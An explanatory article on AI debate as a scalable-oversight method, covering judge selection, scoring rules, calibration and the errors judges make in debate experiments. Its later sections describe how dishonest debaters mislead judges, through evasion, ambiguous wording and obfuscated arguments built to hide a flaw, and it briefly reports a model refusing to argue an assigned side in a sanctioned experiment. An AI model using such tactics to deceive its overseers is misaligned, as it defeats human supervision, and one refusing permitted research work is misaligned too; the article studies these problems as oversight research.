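# Selecting and training human judges for AI debate experiments

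## What a debate experiment asks of its human judge

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer alone. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written by researchers at OpenAI, introduced the idea as a game with one winner and one loser. The proposal was meant to address a weakness in a common training method, in which people rate a system's outputs and the system learns to produce whatever earns high ratings. If the raters cannot tell a true answer from one that merely sounds true, the system learns to give answers that sound true. Several research groups have since tested how often human judges reach the right verdict in debates.

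Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The judge had forgotten about the passport and did not know about the expedited service, but only had to recognise each point as a good one once a debater had made it.

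The hope behind debate is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater who makes a false claim gives an equally capable opponent something to attack. If attacking the claim is easier than defending it, a system trained through many such debates will win most often by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings but not others.

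A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. The full tree of possible points and counterpoints about Bali is far too large to show anyone. But a strong debater chooses the branch that best serves its side, so losing on that branch is evidence that it would have lost on the others too.

An analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, clarifies the judge's role. Let H be a judge who makes quick, simple checks and returns "true" or "false". A judge who answers question q unaided computes H(q). If an AI system proposes an answer x and the judge checks it, together they can settle whether some x exists that H accepts, written ∃x H(q, x). If an opponent can then reply with any y, the problem becomes whether some x exists that H accepts whatever the opponent says, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Irving and colleagues prove that with enough rounds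 and perfect play by the debaters, such a judge can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE. Without an opponent, the judge can settle only problems in the class NP, which computer scientists believe is much smaller. The proof assumes that H gives the right verdict at the final step, which a tired or prejudiced person may not do.

### Questions the experimenters can answer and the judge cannot

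In real use, nobody would know the right answer to the question under debate. Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that if developers knew the answer, they would train the AI system on it directly. In an experiment, however, the experimenters need the right answer to compute judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct. They therefore pick questions whose answers they know but the judge does not.

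The wrong answer also has to be believable. In a 2018 talk about the same research, Askell gave the example of debating whether it is raining outside when the judge can look out of the window. Judges would score perfectly, and the experimenters would learn nothing about their judgment. The judge must also have something to check. If two debaters have seen a coin land and the judge has not, arguing cannot settle whether it came up heads. Irving and Askell add that a full proof of the right answer should not fit inside the debate's length limit, because one debater could then write it out and the opponent would hardly matter. They concede that these requirements conflict with one another and that a single experiment may not meet them all.

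Finally, the debaters must know something the judge does not, or be able to do something the judge cannot. Experimenters can create this difference, called the expertise gap, in two ways.

The simpler way is to hide a text from the judge. The debaters read it and may reveal only small pieces. Irving and colleagues described this in 2018 as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters, and each round of debate could reveal at most about 1.8% of a story. The judge could trust only the quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Fiction suits this task because general knowledge doesn't help the judge guess what happens in an obscure story. In 91% of these debates, the judge's starting odds were between 45–55 and 55–45.

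The alternative is to hide nothing and use debaters who have more knowledge or ability than the judge. This is closer to the situation debate is meant for. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, observe that very capable AI systems will probably differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. Hiding a story from the judge doesn't reproduce the differences in reasoning. But when nothing is hidden, experimenters have less control over the gap between debater and judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people have never heard of, in front of judges recruited online. They could not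 measure exactly how much more the model knew than a given judge, so they inferred the gap from the model's standing on benchmarks and the recruits' lack of expertise, and they acknowledge that this is a limited measure.

### What to compare a debate with

A judge who guesses at random between two answers will be right half the time, and the wording of the question often improves the odds a little. The simplest comparison is therefore the direct-answer baseline, which is how often judges are right when they see only the question and the two answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that people who answered this way were right 60% of the time on questions about stories they could not read.

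The other standard comparison is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues devised. One adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions before deciding. They doubled the adviser's length limit so that the judge would get as much argument per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which one person faces a single system that knows more and may be misleading them. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges were right 78% of the time with consultancy and 88% with debate. Debate's gain was therefore 10 percentage points over consultancy, compared with 28 over the first baseline.

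Kenton and colleagues suspect that consultancy is too easy to beat because the adviser argues for the wrong answer so often. Their results, which come only from AI judges, support this. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but where no text was hidden, it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer directly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists consultancy among the conditions that can induce automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's advice. If judges do worse with an adviser than alone, debate can beat consultancy without helping them. An experiment that reports only the comparison with consultancy can't rule this out.

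Carro and colleagues asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate, and used the first answer as the baseline. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy, a change that could easily be due to chance. Without the baseline, 57.6% would look like guesses that came out slightly better than chance. The low starting point is partly due to the design, since about half of the judges held a mistaken general belief about the topic.

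Consultancy can also test whether the debaters are able to mislead anybody. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small pilots at New York University in which five people who could not program had to say which of two outputs a short piece of code would produce. Across both pilots, the judges were right in 19 of 20 consultancies and 16 of 20 debates. Twenty sessions of each kind are far too few to rank the two methods. But judges who cannot program should not be right 19 times in 20 when their only adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, unless the adviser is bad at deceiving them. Both models were bad at this, since GPT-4 Turbo kept to generalities, while Claude 3 Opus refused to argue when the prompt hinted at deception and sometimes switched sides on easy questions. The team dropped the project in that form and did not count the result against debate.

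### The 2019 proposal

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, wrote their 2019 paper to recruit psychologists, economists, political scientists and others to study the people debate depends on. OpenAI announced plans to hire social scientists full time in the accompanying notice, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019). Language models at the time could not debate well enough to be worth judging, so Irving and Askell suggested using people instead. Two people would debate and a third would judge, which would make it an ordinary social science experiment.

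Irving and Askell put the question for such an experiment this way: "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" The word "winning" matters because people may lie badly, from lack of practice or from distaste, and then the honest debater wins and the judge gets credit for an easy call. Irving and Askell therefore want experimenters to train the debaters, let them practise against each other and keep the ones who win before measuring the judge. (The New York University pilots later ran into the same trouble with AI debaters.) People also give themselves away by tone of voice, or by how long they take to think up a lie. Irving and Askell had played an informal game in which two debaters described a photograph of a cat or a dog to a judge who could not see it, and each could reveal one pixel at the end. The honest player usually won. But a judge could spoil the game by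 giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, which is easier for the player describing the real animal than for the one inventing another.

AI systems can now do the debating, as they did for Khan and colleagues and for Carro and colleagues. But in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, still suggests human stand-ins for methods that AI models cannot yet carry out.

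Irving and Askell worried mainly about how debate affects a judge's faults, and they describe debate as an amplifier. If a judge is biased but willing to adjust when someone exposes the bias, an honest debater can win by exposing it, and the verdict will be better than the judge's unaided opinion. But if the judge enjoys hearing the bias confirmed, debaters win by confirming it, and a system trained on those verdicts will get increasingly good at doing so. If this is right, debate works with judges above a certain threshold of ability and fails with judges below it. Askell called this the "positive amplification threshold" in her talk and described it as speculative. In the paper, they also call the threshold model "only intuition" and mention ways it could be wrong. The region between clear success and clear failure might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions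 that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

Irving and Askell did not know whether people are above or below the threshold. An average over a group of judges would not settle the question, because debate could help the better half and harm the rest while leaving the average unchanged. A test of the model would have to compare judges of different skill, each with and without debate. If the model is right, the choice of judges matters much more than it would if weak judges only added noise.

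Irving and Askell borrowed from forecasting for their approach to choosing judges. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found amateur "superforecasters" who, for years, predicted world events better than their peers and better than many professionals. A little training also improved forecasters in general. Irving and Askell hoped that a similar programme could find, train or assemble "superjudges". They saw an advantage over most social science, which studies people as they are, because researchers building a method of supervision can train the judges and remove those who still do badly, provided that the removal does not introduce a bias.

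The analogy is weaker in one respect, because events eventually show whether a forecast was right, while a judge's verdict can be scored only on questions whose answers the experimenters already have. Debate is meant for questions whose answers they don't have. The number of judges needed is also a problem. Irving and Askell could not rule out needing thousands to tens of thousands of people for millions of short interactions. When an audience member asked Askell how she would keep out trolls at that scale, she answered that the judgments would come from a large vetted pool of people who judge well or have learned to. If judging well took a very rare talent, there would be too few people to fill such a pool.

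The paper lists seven questions for social scientists. Three of them concern which questions people answer well, what restrictions would make debates easier to judge, and whether judges do better in groups. The other four are about the individual judge:

1. How skilled are people by default? A person picked at random, with no training, might fall for fallacies that debaters would then learn to use.
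2. Can experimenters tell good judges from bad? They could compare a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, of people who had more time, or of recognised experts. Ideally the filter would work without the right answers, but testing the filter requires them. Irving and Askell warn that knowledge of a field may be quite different from skill at judging debates.
3. Does the skill carry over from one subject to another? Expertise often does not. The ability to evaluate an argument might, and without some such transfer a good score in an experiment says little about new questions.
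4. Can people learn to judge better? The candidates include practice, peer review, tournaments, exercises against known biases, and argument mapping, which means drawing out the structure of an argument.

The open problems about human judgment in the UK AI Security Institute's agenda still come from this paper. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write in their 2026 workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, that cognitive science has so far had a limited role in how developers build frontier AI systems.

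Irving and Askell had also tried a few debates among people at OpenAI, with experts debating in front of lay judges. One was about whether two classes of problem, P and BPP, are probably equal. P contains the problems that a computer can solve reasonably fast, and BPP those it can solve reasonably fast if it may also make random choices and run a small risk of error. The debaters could point to a snippet of a mathematical definition on Wikipedia. To keep the liar's manner from revealing who was lying, they wrote out nearly the whole debate with very little input from the layperson in the room, intending to show the transcript to other lay judges afterwards. Even the layperson in the room picked the liar, having misunderstood the question. The mistake would have been easy to correct, but the honest debater had no way of knowing what the judge was thinking and never corrected it.

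For the next debate, Irving and Askell let the judge comment and ask questions throughout. The subject was how fast a quantum computer could solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of inputs makes a logical circuit output true. The question had no proven answer, so the view that both debaters held was treated as the right one. The judge asked for definitions of almost every term, admitted that much of the exchange was over their head, and asked the debaters to agree on a piece of evidence or a simple claim that could settle the matter. The judge and everyone who later read the transcript identified the honest debater. Irving and Askell say that the transcripts are not data, and the two debates differed in subject as well as format, so the judge's questions may not fully explain this result. A judge who talks with the debaters can also pick up the tells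 that the written transcript was supposed to remove, so Irving and Askell still showed the finished text to people who had not been in the room.

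## Scoring a judge: accuracy, confidence and cost

The two debates at OpenAI produced transcripts but no measurements. In 2023, Michael and colleagues ran similar debates at New York University as a full experiment. They scored judges on their verdicts, their confidence and the length of the debate.

### The New York University experiment

Nineteen people took part between February and August 2023, serving as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive debating, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. They were far more used to argument than a random member of the public, and they knew the debaters' tactics because they had debated too.

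The questions about the hidden science fiction stories came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset. The team wanted questions that a single quotation would not settle, so they kept those that met three conditions. Most people who had 45 seconds with the story answered incorrectly, everyone with unlimited time answered correctly, and the readers with unlimited time said the question took more than a sentence or two of context to answer. The wrong answer in each session was the one those same readers had most often chosen as the best distractor.

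A debate began with the judge stating a probability for each answer. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns. Between rounds, the judge could comment or ask questions. The judge then had to give new probabilities and decide whether to continue. Judges saw the speeches in a round only once both debaters had submitted them, because the dishonest debater often took longer. Nobody judged two questions about the same story.

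The team also ran sessions in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, argued in place of the people. The judges were human throughout. In total there were 413 sessions:

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
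| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

(The last column uses the scoring rule explained below.)

If debate and consultancy between people were equally good, a gap of at least 10 points would occur by chance about one time in 25 (p = 0.04). That is fairly weak evidence, and the conditions did not run side by side. The team developed consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 in July, while participants joined and left. Adjusting for who had judged what gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. The result is easier to believe because Khan and colleagues later found the same 10-point gap with other judges and with AI debaters. The two GPT-4 conditions did not differ detectably from each other or from either human condition.

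Judges could not have reached 100% accuracy, because some of the questions were flawed. After each debate the debaters, who had read the story, rated from 1 to 5 whether the answer marked as correct really was. They gave a 3, meaning that the two answers were equally defensible, in 10% of cases. They gave a 2 in 1% of cases and a 1 in 2%. Michael and colleagues counted each 3 as a 50% chance of a right verdict and the lower ratings as wrong verdicts, which gave a ceiling of about 92.5%. By that estimate, the judges of human debates scored 8.5 points below the ceiling.

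The true ceiling may be higher. The judges had to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, and they could sometimes guess what the writer had in mind even when the writer was mistaken. But some estimate of the ceiling is necessary, since 84% accuracy would be close to perfect if the ceiling were 85%.

### Honest and dishonest advisers

In consultancy, a single accuracy figure can hide how a judge reaches verdicts. A judge who always believes the consultant and one who never does will both be right half the time. Reporting accuracy separately for honest consultants, who argue for the right answer, and dishonest ones distinguishes these judges, because the first scores 100% with honest consultants and 0% with dishonest ones, while the second does the reverse.

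Dishonest human consultants deceived the judges 40% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74% and consultants were honest about half the time, so judges must have been right in nearly 90% of the sessions with an honest human consultant. Most of their errors came from believing dishonest consultants.

The pattern was reversed with GPT-4. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest this is because a badly told lie is a strong clue, while a judge who catches no lie can't be quite sure there isn't one. GPT-4 was also a poor source of evidence. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repeated.

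These figures come from experiments with GPT-4, which is now outdated, so they are a poor guide to how judges fare against later models. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had the later model GPT-4o argue about factual claims concerning COVID-19. Their results work out at 84% accuracy when a GPT-4o consultant defended the truth and 37% when it defended a falsehood, whereas judges had been right 87% of the time against a lying GPT-4. The change of model may not fully explain the drop, because the task was different and many of the later judges already held views on COVID-19, but GPT-4 was still an easy opponent. Claude Opus 4.5, which Carro and colleagues used, is much newer than GPT-4o.

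### A scoring rule for probabilities

Judge accuracy gives the same credit to a judge who leans 51% towards the right answer as to one who is certain of it. Michael and colleagues therefore scored judges on their final probabilities with this rule:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here S is the judge's score, p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. The base-2 logarithm is zero when p is 1 and falls as p falls, so no score is above zero. A judge who immediately gives both answers 50% scores −1. Before any penalty for length, a judge who gives the correct answer 99% loses almost nothing, but one who gives the wrong answer 99%, leaving 1% for the correct one, loses 6.6 points.

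The purpose of the logarithm is to make honesty the best policy. Suppose that a judge privately thinks the first answer has a probability q of being right, but reports p. Leaving the penalty aside, the judge can expect to score

q log₂(p) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − p)

on average. As p rises, the first term improves and the second gets worse. The slope of the whole expression is proportional to q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). This is positive while p is below q, zero when p equals q and negative above it, so the expected score is highest when the judge reports exactly q. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. The penalty does not disturb it, because 0.05t is the same whatever probability the judge reports.

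Scoring judges by p itself, without the logarithm, would train them to overstate their confidence. A judge who thought an answer 84% likely to be correct would get the highest average score by claiming to be certain of it.

Take two judges who are each right 84% of the time. One always puts 95% on the favoured answer. When this judge is right, the score is log₂(0.95), or −0.07, and when the judge is wrong it is log₂(0.05), or −4.32. The average is

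0.84 × (−0.07) + 0.16 × (−4.32) ≈ −0.75

before the turn penalty. The other judge always says 84%, which earns −0.25 when right and −2.64 when wrong:

0.84 × (−0.25) + 0.16 × (−2.64) ≈ −0.63

These two judges are equally accurate, but the overconfident one scores 0.12 points lower per debate, which is more than the penalty for two extra rounds. A third judge with the same accuracy who always said 99% would average about −1.08, worse than a judge with no opinion would score.

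Participants earned an hourly wage regardless of score, so their incentive to score well was a place on a leaderboard. The team asked them to maximise their average score over all their debates, because the scoring rule rewards honesty only when people are trying to do that. A participant who was well behind and cared only about finishing first might do better by gambling on extreme probabilities.

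### What the judge's attention costs

The second half of the rule, 0.05t, penalizes longer debates. Without it, debaters might eventually quote the entire story, and the judge would no longer know less than the debaters. The team chose 0.05 so that a judge who was 90% sure would still gain from another round that raised this to 92%.

Judges of human debates averaged −0.89. In each of the other three conditions the average was below −1, so judges would have scored better on average by declaring 50–50 at the outset. The turn penalty accounts for only part of this. The penalty for four rounds is at most 0.2 points, and without it the judges in human consultancy would still have averaged slightly below −1, despite being right 74% of the time. A judge with that accuracy who always said 74% would have averaged −0.83. The actual judges scored lower because they were very confident in some of their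 wrong answers.

Even in human debate, the average score without the penalty is about −0.75 to −0.8, roughly that of the hypothetical judge who always says 95%. Real judges did not beat the judge who always says 84%, although varying their confidence from one debate to the next should have let them do so.

Human debates were also more efficient than human consultancies by other measures. They were 68% as long and revealed 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8%. Consultants quoted more in each round, perhaps because a judge has little reason to believe their claims without evidence. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility when the opponent fails to refute it.

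Running the experiment takes much more time and effort than the formula accounts for. Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results. In his slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, team member Bowman calls the 84% accuracy "good but not perfect" and suggests that, after such an intensive effort, there may be few easy ways left to improve it on these questions. Khan and colleagues used more than a thousand hours of judges' time.

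### Calibration

A judge is well calibrated if answers that the judge calls 70% likely are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says the aim is a judge calibrated enough to avoid serious mistakes on questions that people could not otherwise judge. Calibration could also affect what AI debaters learn. In the training method that Bowman outlines, the debaters' reward is the judge's confidence in their answer, so a judge who is too easily convinced rewards convincing falsehoods too highly.

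The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. The experimenter sorts verdicts into bins by stated confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and finds the absolute gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin. Using absolute gaps keeps overconfidence in one bin from canceling underconfidence in another. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the verdicts. Suppose a judge gives 60 of 100 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 88% of them right, then gives the other 40 with 65% confidence and gets 75% right. The gaps are 0.07 and 0.10, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.10, or about 0.08.

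Michael and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.11 for final verdicts in human debate, 0.16 in AI debate and 0.17 in both kinds of consultancy. A judge who always says 95% and is right 84% of the time would also have an error of 0.11. Part of each figure is noise. When a bin holds only a few verdicts, its accuracy will differ from the stated confidence by chance, even if the judge is perfectly calibrated. Because the measure ignores the sign of these differences, they add up instead of cancelling out. Human debate had the most sessions, so chance inflated its error the least, which may partly explain why its error was the lowest.

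To get more data per bin, the team also plotted the probabilities that judges gave at every turn. Judges in all four conditions were overconfident when they claimed to be more than 90% sure. Below that level, they were underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. AI debate had the lowest calibration error on this measure, apparently because so many of its judges had learned very little and stayed between 50% and 60%.

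A judge who says 84% every time and is right 84% of the time has zero calibration error, but the stated confidence doesn't help identify the 16% of verdicts that are wrong. Experimenters therefore need to check separately whether a judge is right more often when more confident.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Rahman and colleagues report 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Debate was clearly better, but its judges scored only slightly better than 0.25. Judges in both conditions were overconfident, especially when they stated probabilities above 80%.

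### Whether confidence marks the good verdicts

If confident verdicts are more reliable, a supervisor can act on those and set the rest aside. Bowman builds this into the protocol by letting the judge decline to give a confident verdict when neither side has made a compelling case. The price is coverage, the share of questions that still get an answer. Four experiments allow a comparison between all verdicts and the most confident ones:

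| Study | Confidence scale | Accuracy, all verdicts | Accuracy, most confident verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Probability | 84% | 88% (at 95% or more) |
| Khan and colleagues | Probability, 5% to 95% | 88% | 94% (at 75% or more) |
| Carro and colleagues | Rating, 0 to 100 | 61.3% | 75.0% (at 85 or more) |
| Liu and colleagues | Rating, 1 to 7 | about 52% | under 50% (at 6 or 7) |

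In human debates at New York University, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were only four percentage points more accurate than verdicts overall. The judges were overconfident in these verdicts, since about one in eight was wrong and at most one in 20 should have been.

Filtering by confidence helped more in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. When they discarded verdicts below 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. Their judges tended to be underconfident in debates, so verdicts at 75% or above were more reliable than the stated confidence implied. The task was much like the one at New York University, but these judges had gone through training and selection.

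Carro and colleagues pooled the verdicts that individual judges gave after reading a debate but before any group discussion. Accuracy rose steadily as they raised the confidence threshold for including a verdict, from 61.3% with no threshold to 74.0% at a rating of 75 and 75.0% at 85. Confidence therefore helped predict accuracy, but a quarter of the verdicts at the highest threshold were still wrong, and only 27.6% of all verdicts met it. In consultancy, judges became more confident on average without becoming more accurate.

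Carro and colleagues also tried small-group votes weighted by each judge's confidence. After the debate, weighted votes were right 65.3% of the time and ordinary majority votes 62.5%. But weighted votes had the same 2.8-point lead before the debate, so debate improved both kinds of vote equally.

The exception is *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), in which 369 people each judged one debate between two AI debaters who accused different suspects in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a persuasive trick such as needless jargon or extra length. Of the 107 judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7, fewer than half were right. Confidence had no meaningful relationship with accuracy. It was weakly related to siding with the debater who used the trick, and the odds of doing so were 19% higher for each extra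 point of confidence (p = 0.048).

Chance is unlikely to explain the conflict with Carro and colleagues. Both results concern the most confident judgments, a little over a quarter of the total. With 107 judges, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, and the two results differ by more than 25 points.

The tricks cannot be why accuracy was so low, because they helped the true side as often as the false one, and people who read the untouched debates were also right only about half the time. But the tricks may have given some judges unwarranted confidence. Liu and colleagues tested each manipulated debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one moved towards the side with the trick and none moved away, which selected for debates that could sway a judge.

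Lack of practice is another possible explanation. At New York University, people judged many debates and learned the right answer after each one, so they could find out how often they were right when they said 90%. Liu and colleagues' judges had one short practice debate with feedback, then a single real debate with none. Their confidence ratings also had no consequences, whereas a New York University judge who said 95% and was wrong dropped down the leaderboard. A 6 out of 7 may express a feeling of conviction that the judge has never had to compare with results. But inexperience and an imprecise scale can't be the whole explanation, because Carro and colleagues' judges also saw only one debate each and gave a rating, and their more confident verdicts were more often correct.

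The choice of questions looks more promising as an explanation. Liu and colleagues used only four stories, and accuracy ranged from 72% on the easiest to 29% on the hardest. (The true side spoke first in the two easier stories and second in the two harder ones, so speaking order may have contributed to the difference.) When 71% of judges get a story wrong, the debate has probably given them a convincing reason for the wrong answer, and the judges who find it most convincing will be the most confident. On an easy story, the most confident judges will tend to be right for the same reason. Pooling the four stories could then hide any relationship between confidence and accuracy. The other experiments used many more questions. The human debates at New York University covered about 54 stories, and Carro and colleagues drew on 100 pairs of statements, so a few misleading questions could have less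 effect on the overall results.

Comparing confidence with accuracy within each story would test this explanation. If it is right, confidence is a useful filter only on questions where the debate leads most judges to the right answer. A supervisor who knows the answers can check whether a set of questions meets this condition. In real use, no one could tell the misleading questions from the others, and the most confident verdicts on them would be the most likely to be wrong.

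## The errors judges make

A wrong verdict can result from the judge's own mistake, a poor argument by the honest debater, or a question with no clear answer. Better selection and training can only prevent judges' own mistakes, so it matters how many wrong verdicts those mistakes cause.

### Wrong verdicts at New York University

Michael and colleagues labelled what went wrong in each incorrect verdict from their human debates and consultancies. A verdict could get more than one label, so the columns below add up to more than 100%. The percentages correspond to 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies.

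| What went wrong | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side did not present important evidence when needed | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played on a false intuition of the judge | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest side did not respond to the opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
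| Question was faulty | 13% | 4% |
| Judge relied on superficial behaviour | 13% | 8% |
| Judge switched answers and stopped at once | 8% | 4% |
| Rhetoric and style won the judge over | 8% | 8% |
| Honest side said something false and got caught | 8% | 4% |
| Question turned on slight differences in meaning | 8% | 0% |
| Debate was hard to follow even for an attentive judge | 4% | 4% |
| Answer required a large inference beyond the text | 4% | 8% |
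| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

Inattention was the judges' most common fault in debates. In nine of the 24, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In four, the judge misread the question. A more careful judge could have avoided these mistakes, and a simple rule could stop judges from ending a debate too early.

When an error comes from a false intuition, it is harder to tell whether the judge or the honest debater was at fault. The judges had not read the story, so they had to fill the gaps with assumptions about how people behave and how stories usually go. In seven debates, the dishonest debater exploited such an assumption. A better judge might have been less sure of it, but would still have needed the honest debater to give a reason to drop it.

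In 11 debates, the honest debater failed to make good use of the evidence in the story. Judges could not weigh quotations that nobody had produced, but they could ask questions between rounds. In a few consultancies, judges who questioned carefully drew out the right evidence even from a dishonest consultant with every reason to hide it. Better questions might therefore have reversed some of the 11 verdicts.

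If more attentive judges had got all nine of those debates right, accuracy would have risen from 84% to 90%. Reading the question correctly could have raised it to at most 87%, and better use of evidence by the honest debaters to at most 92%. The real gains would probably have been smaller, because a verdict with several labels might have stayed wrong for another reason. The gains also can't be added together, since the same verdict may count towards more than one of them.

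Only three of the wrong verdicts in debates involved a faulty question, and at most three more depended on fine differences of meaning or on a large inference. That is at most six of the 154 debates, whereas the estimated accuracy ceiling of 92.5% implied that flawed questions would cause about 12 wrong verdicts. Unless the labels missed some ambiguous questions, the true ceiling was higher than estimated and more of the errors were avoidable.

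In consultancies, judges erred mainly because they never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, evidence that an opponent in a debate would have had every reason to supply. Michael and colleagues expect this error to become more common as consultants get better at hiding evidence or have more material to hide it in. Their judges also said consultancies felt considerably harder to judge than debates.

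These percentages are rough. With 24 verdicts, 38% is compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 57%. The people who assigned the labels also knew the right answer, and an argument can look clearer in hindsight than it did to the judge. They labelled only the wrong verdicts, so if honest debaters overlooked good evidence as often in the debates that judges got right, those oversights explain less than 46% of the errors.

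Mistakes by dishonest debaters do not appear in the table because they tend to lead to correct verdicts. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes may account for part of the 84% accuracy. Finding them would require inventing a better lie for each debate and guessing whether the judge would have believed it.

Some judges made errors because they usually decided against a debater caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to penalise lies heavily. This rule is sensible, but it works only if honest debaters never say anything false. At least one honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it was the best strategy, and another misread part of the story.

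### Arguments too long to check

In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates at OpenAI that went wrong even with good judges. In the second half of 2019, the team wanted a format in which judges would pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require an understanding of physics but little calculation. One puzzle is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The debaters understood the team's best questions deeply, but the judges found them very confusing, even though no text was hidden from them.

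The team first planned to show transcripts to large numbers of workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers rushed, so careless judging was an obvious possible cause of failure. The team then switched to better judges who could talk with the debaters, but the debates still did not work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. This is the experimenters' impression and not a measured accuracy, because the team had given up statistical comparisons in favour of quick trials. Still, it is a reason not to expect better judges to fix a debate format that gives the honest side no real advantage.

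Part of the problem was that a dishonest debater could evade questions by ignoring them, pretending not to understand them or answering with other questions, and the judge would lose track of which objections still needed a reply. A well-organised judge might catch some of these evasions.

Ambiguous wording was harder to deal with. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which displaces more water once the air has gone, or the ice and air together, whose total displacement does not change. The argument needs the first meaning to show that displacement rises and the second to show that water spills over. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the opponent could claim to have meant whatever made that step true. Explaining the trick took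 up much of the space the format allowed. The judge could not simply punish ambiguity, because honest debaters also made ambiguous statements.

The team's remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater put questions to a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy does not know which step is now under attack, so it cannot pick the convenient meaning. (Nobody can copy a human debater, so the people standing in for AI systems went back to the earlier point, settled the meaning and replayed the debate from there.)

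A further problem remained even with cross-examination. A dishonest debater could present a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater was able to locate. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and logic provides a recipe for making one. Suppose that a dishonest debater has to defend a false statement, F. The debater picks another statement, A, which both sides think is as likely to be true as false, and argues:

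1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together, these steps imply F. If A is true, step 2 is wrong, because F is false. If A is false, step 1 is wrong. So exactly one step is wrong, but the honest debater cannot tell which without finding out whether A is true. The dishonest debater can then defend each step in the same way, with new statements that are also as likely to be true as false. After d rounds of splitting, the argument has 2ᵈ steps, and the one wrong step is equally likely to be any of them. After five rounds, a judge who checks one of the 32 steps at random has about a 3% chance of finding the mistake.

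Judges can struggle to tell a long honest argument, in which every step is sound, from an obfuscated one, a dishonest argument in which almost every step is sound. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest opponent can say the same about an honest argument. Under OpenAI's rules, the judge accepted an argument if the opponent could not show a flaw, so the dishonest debater won. A rule that rejected such arguments would also reject long honest ones. The team later constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions it had been studying.

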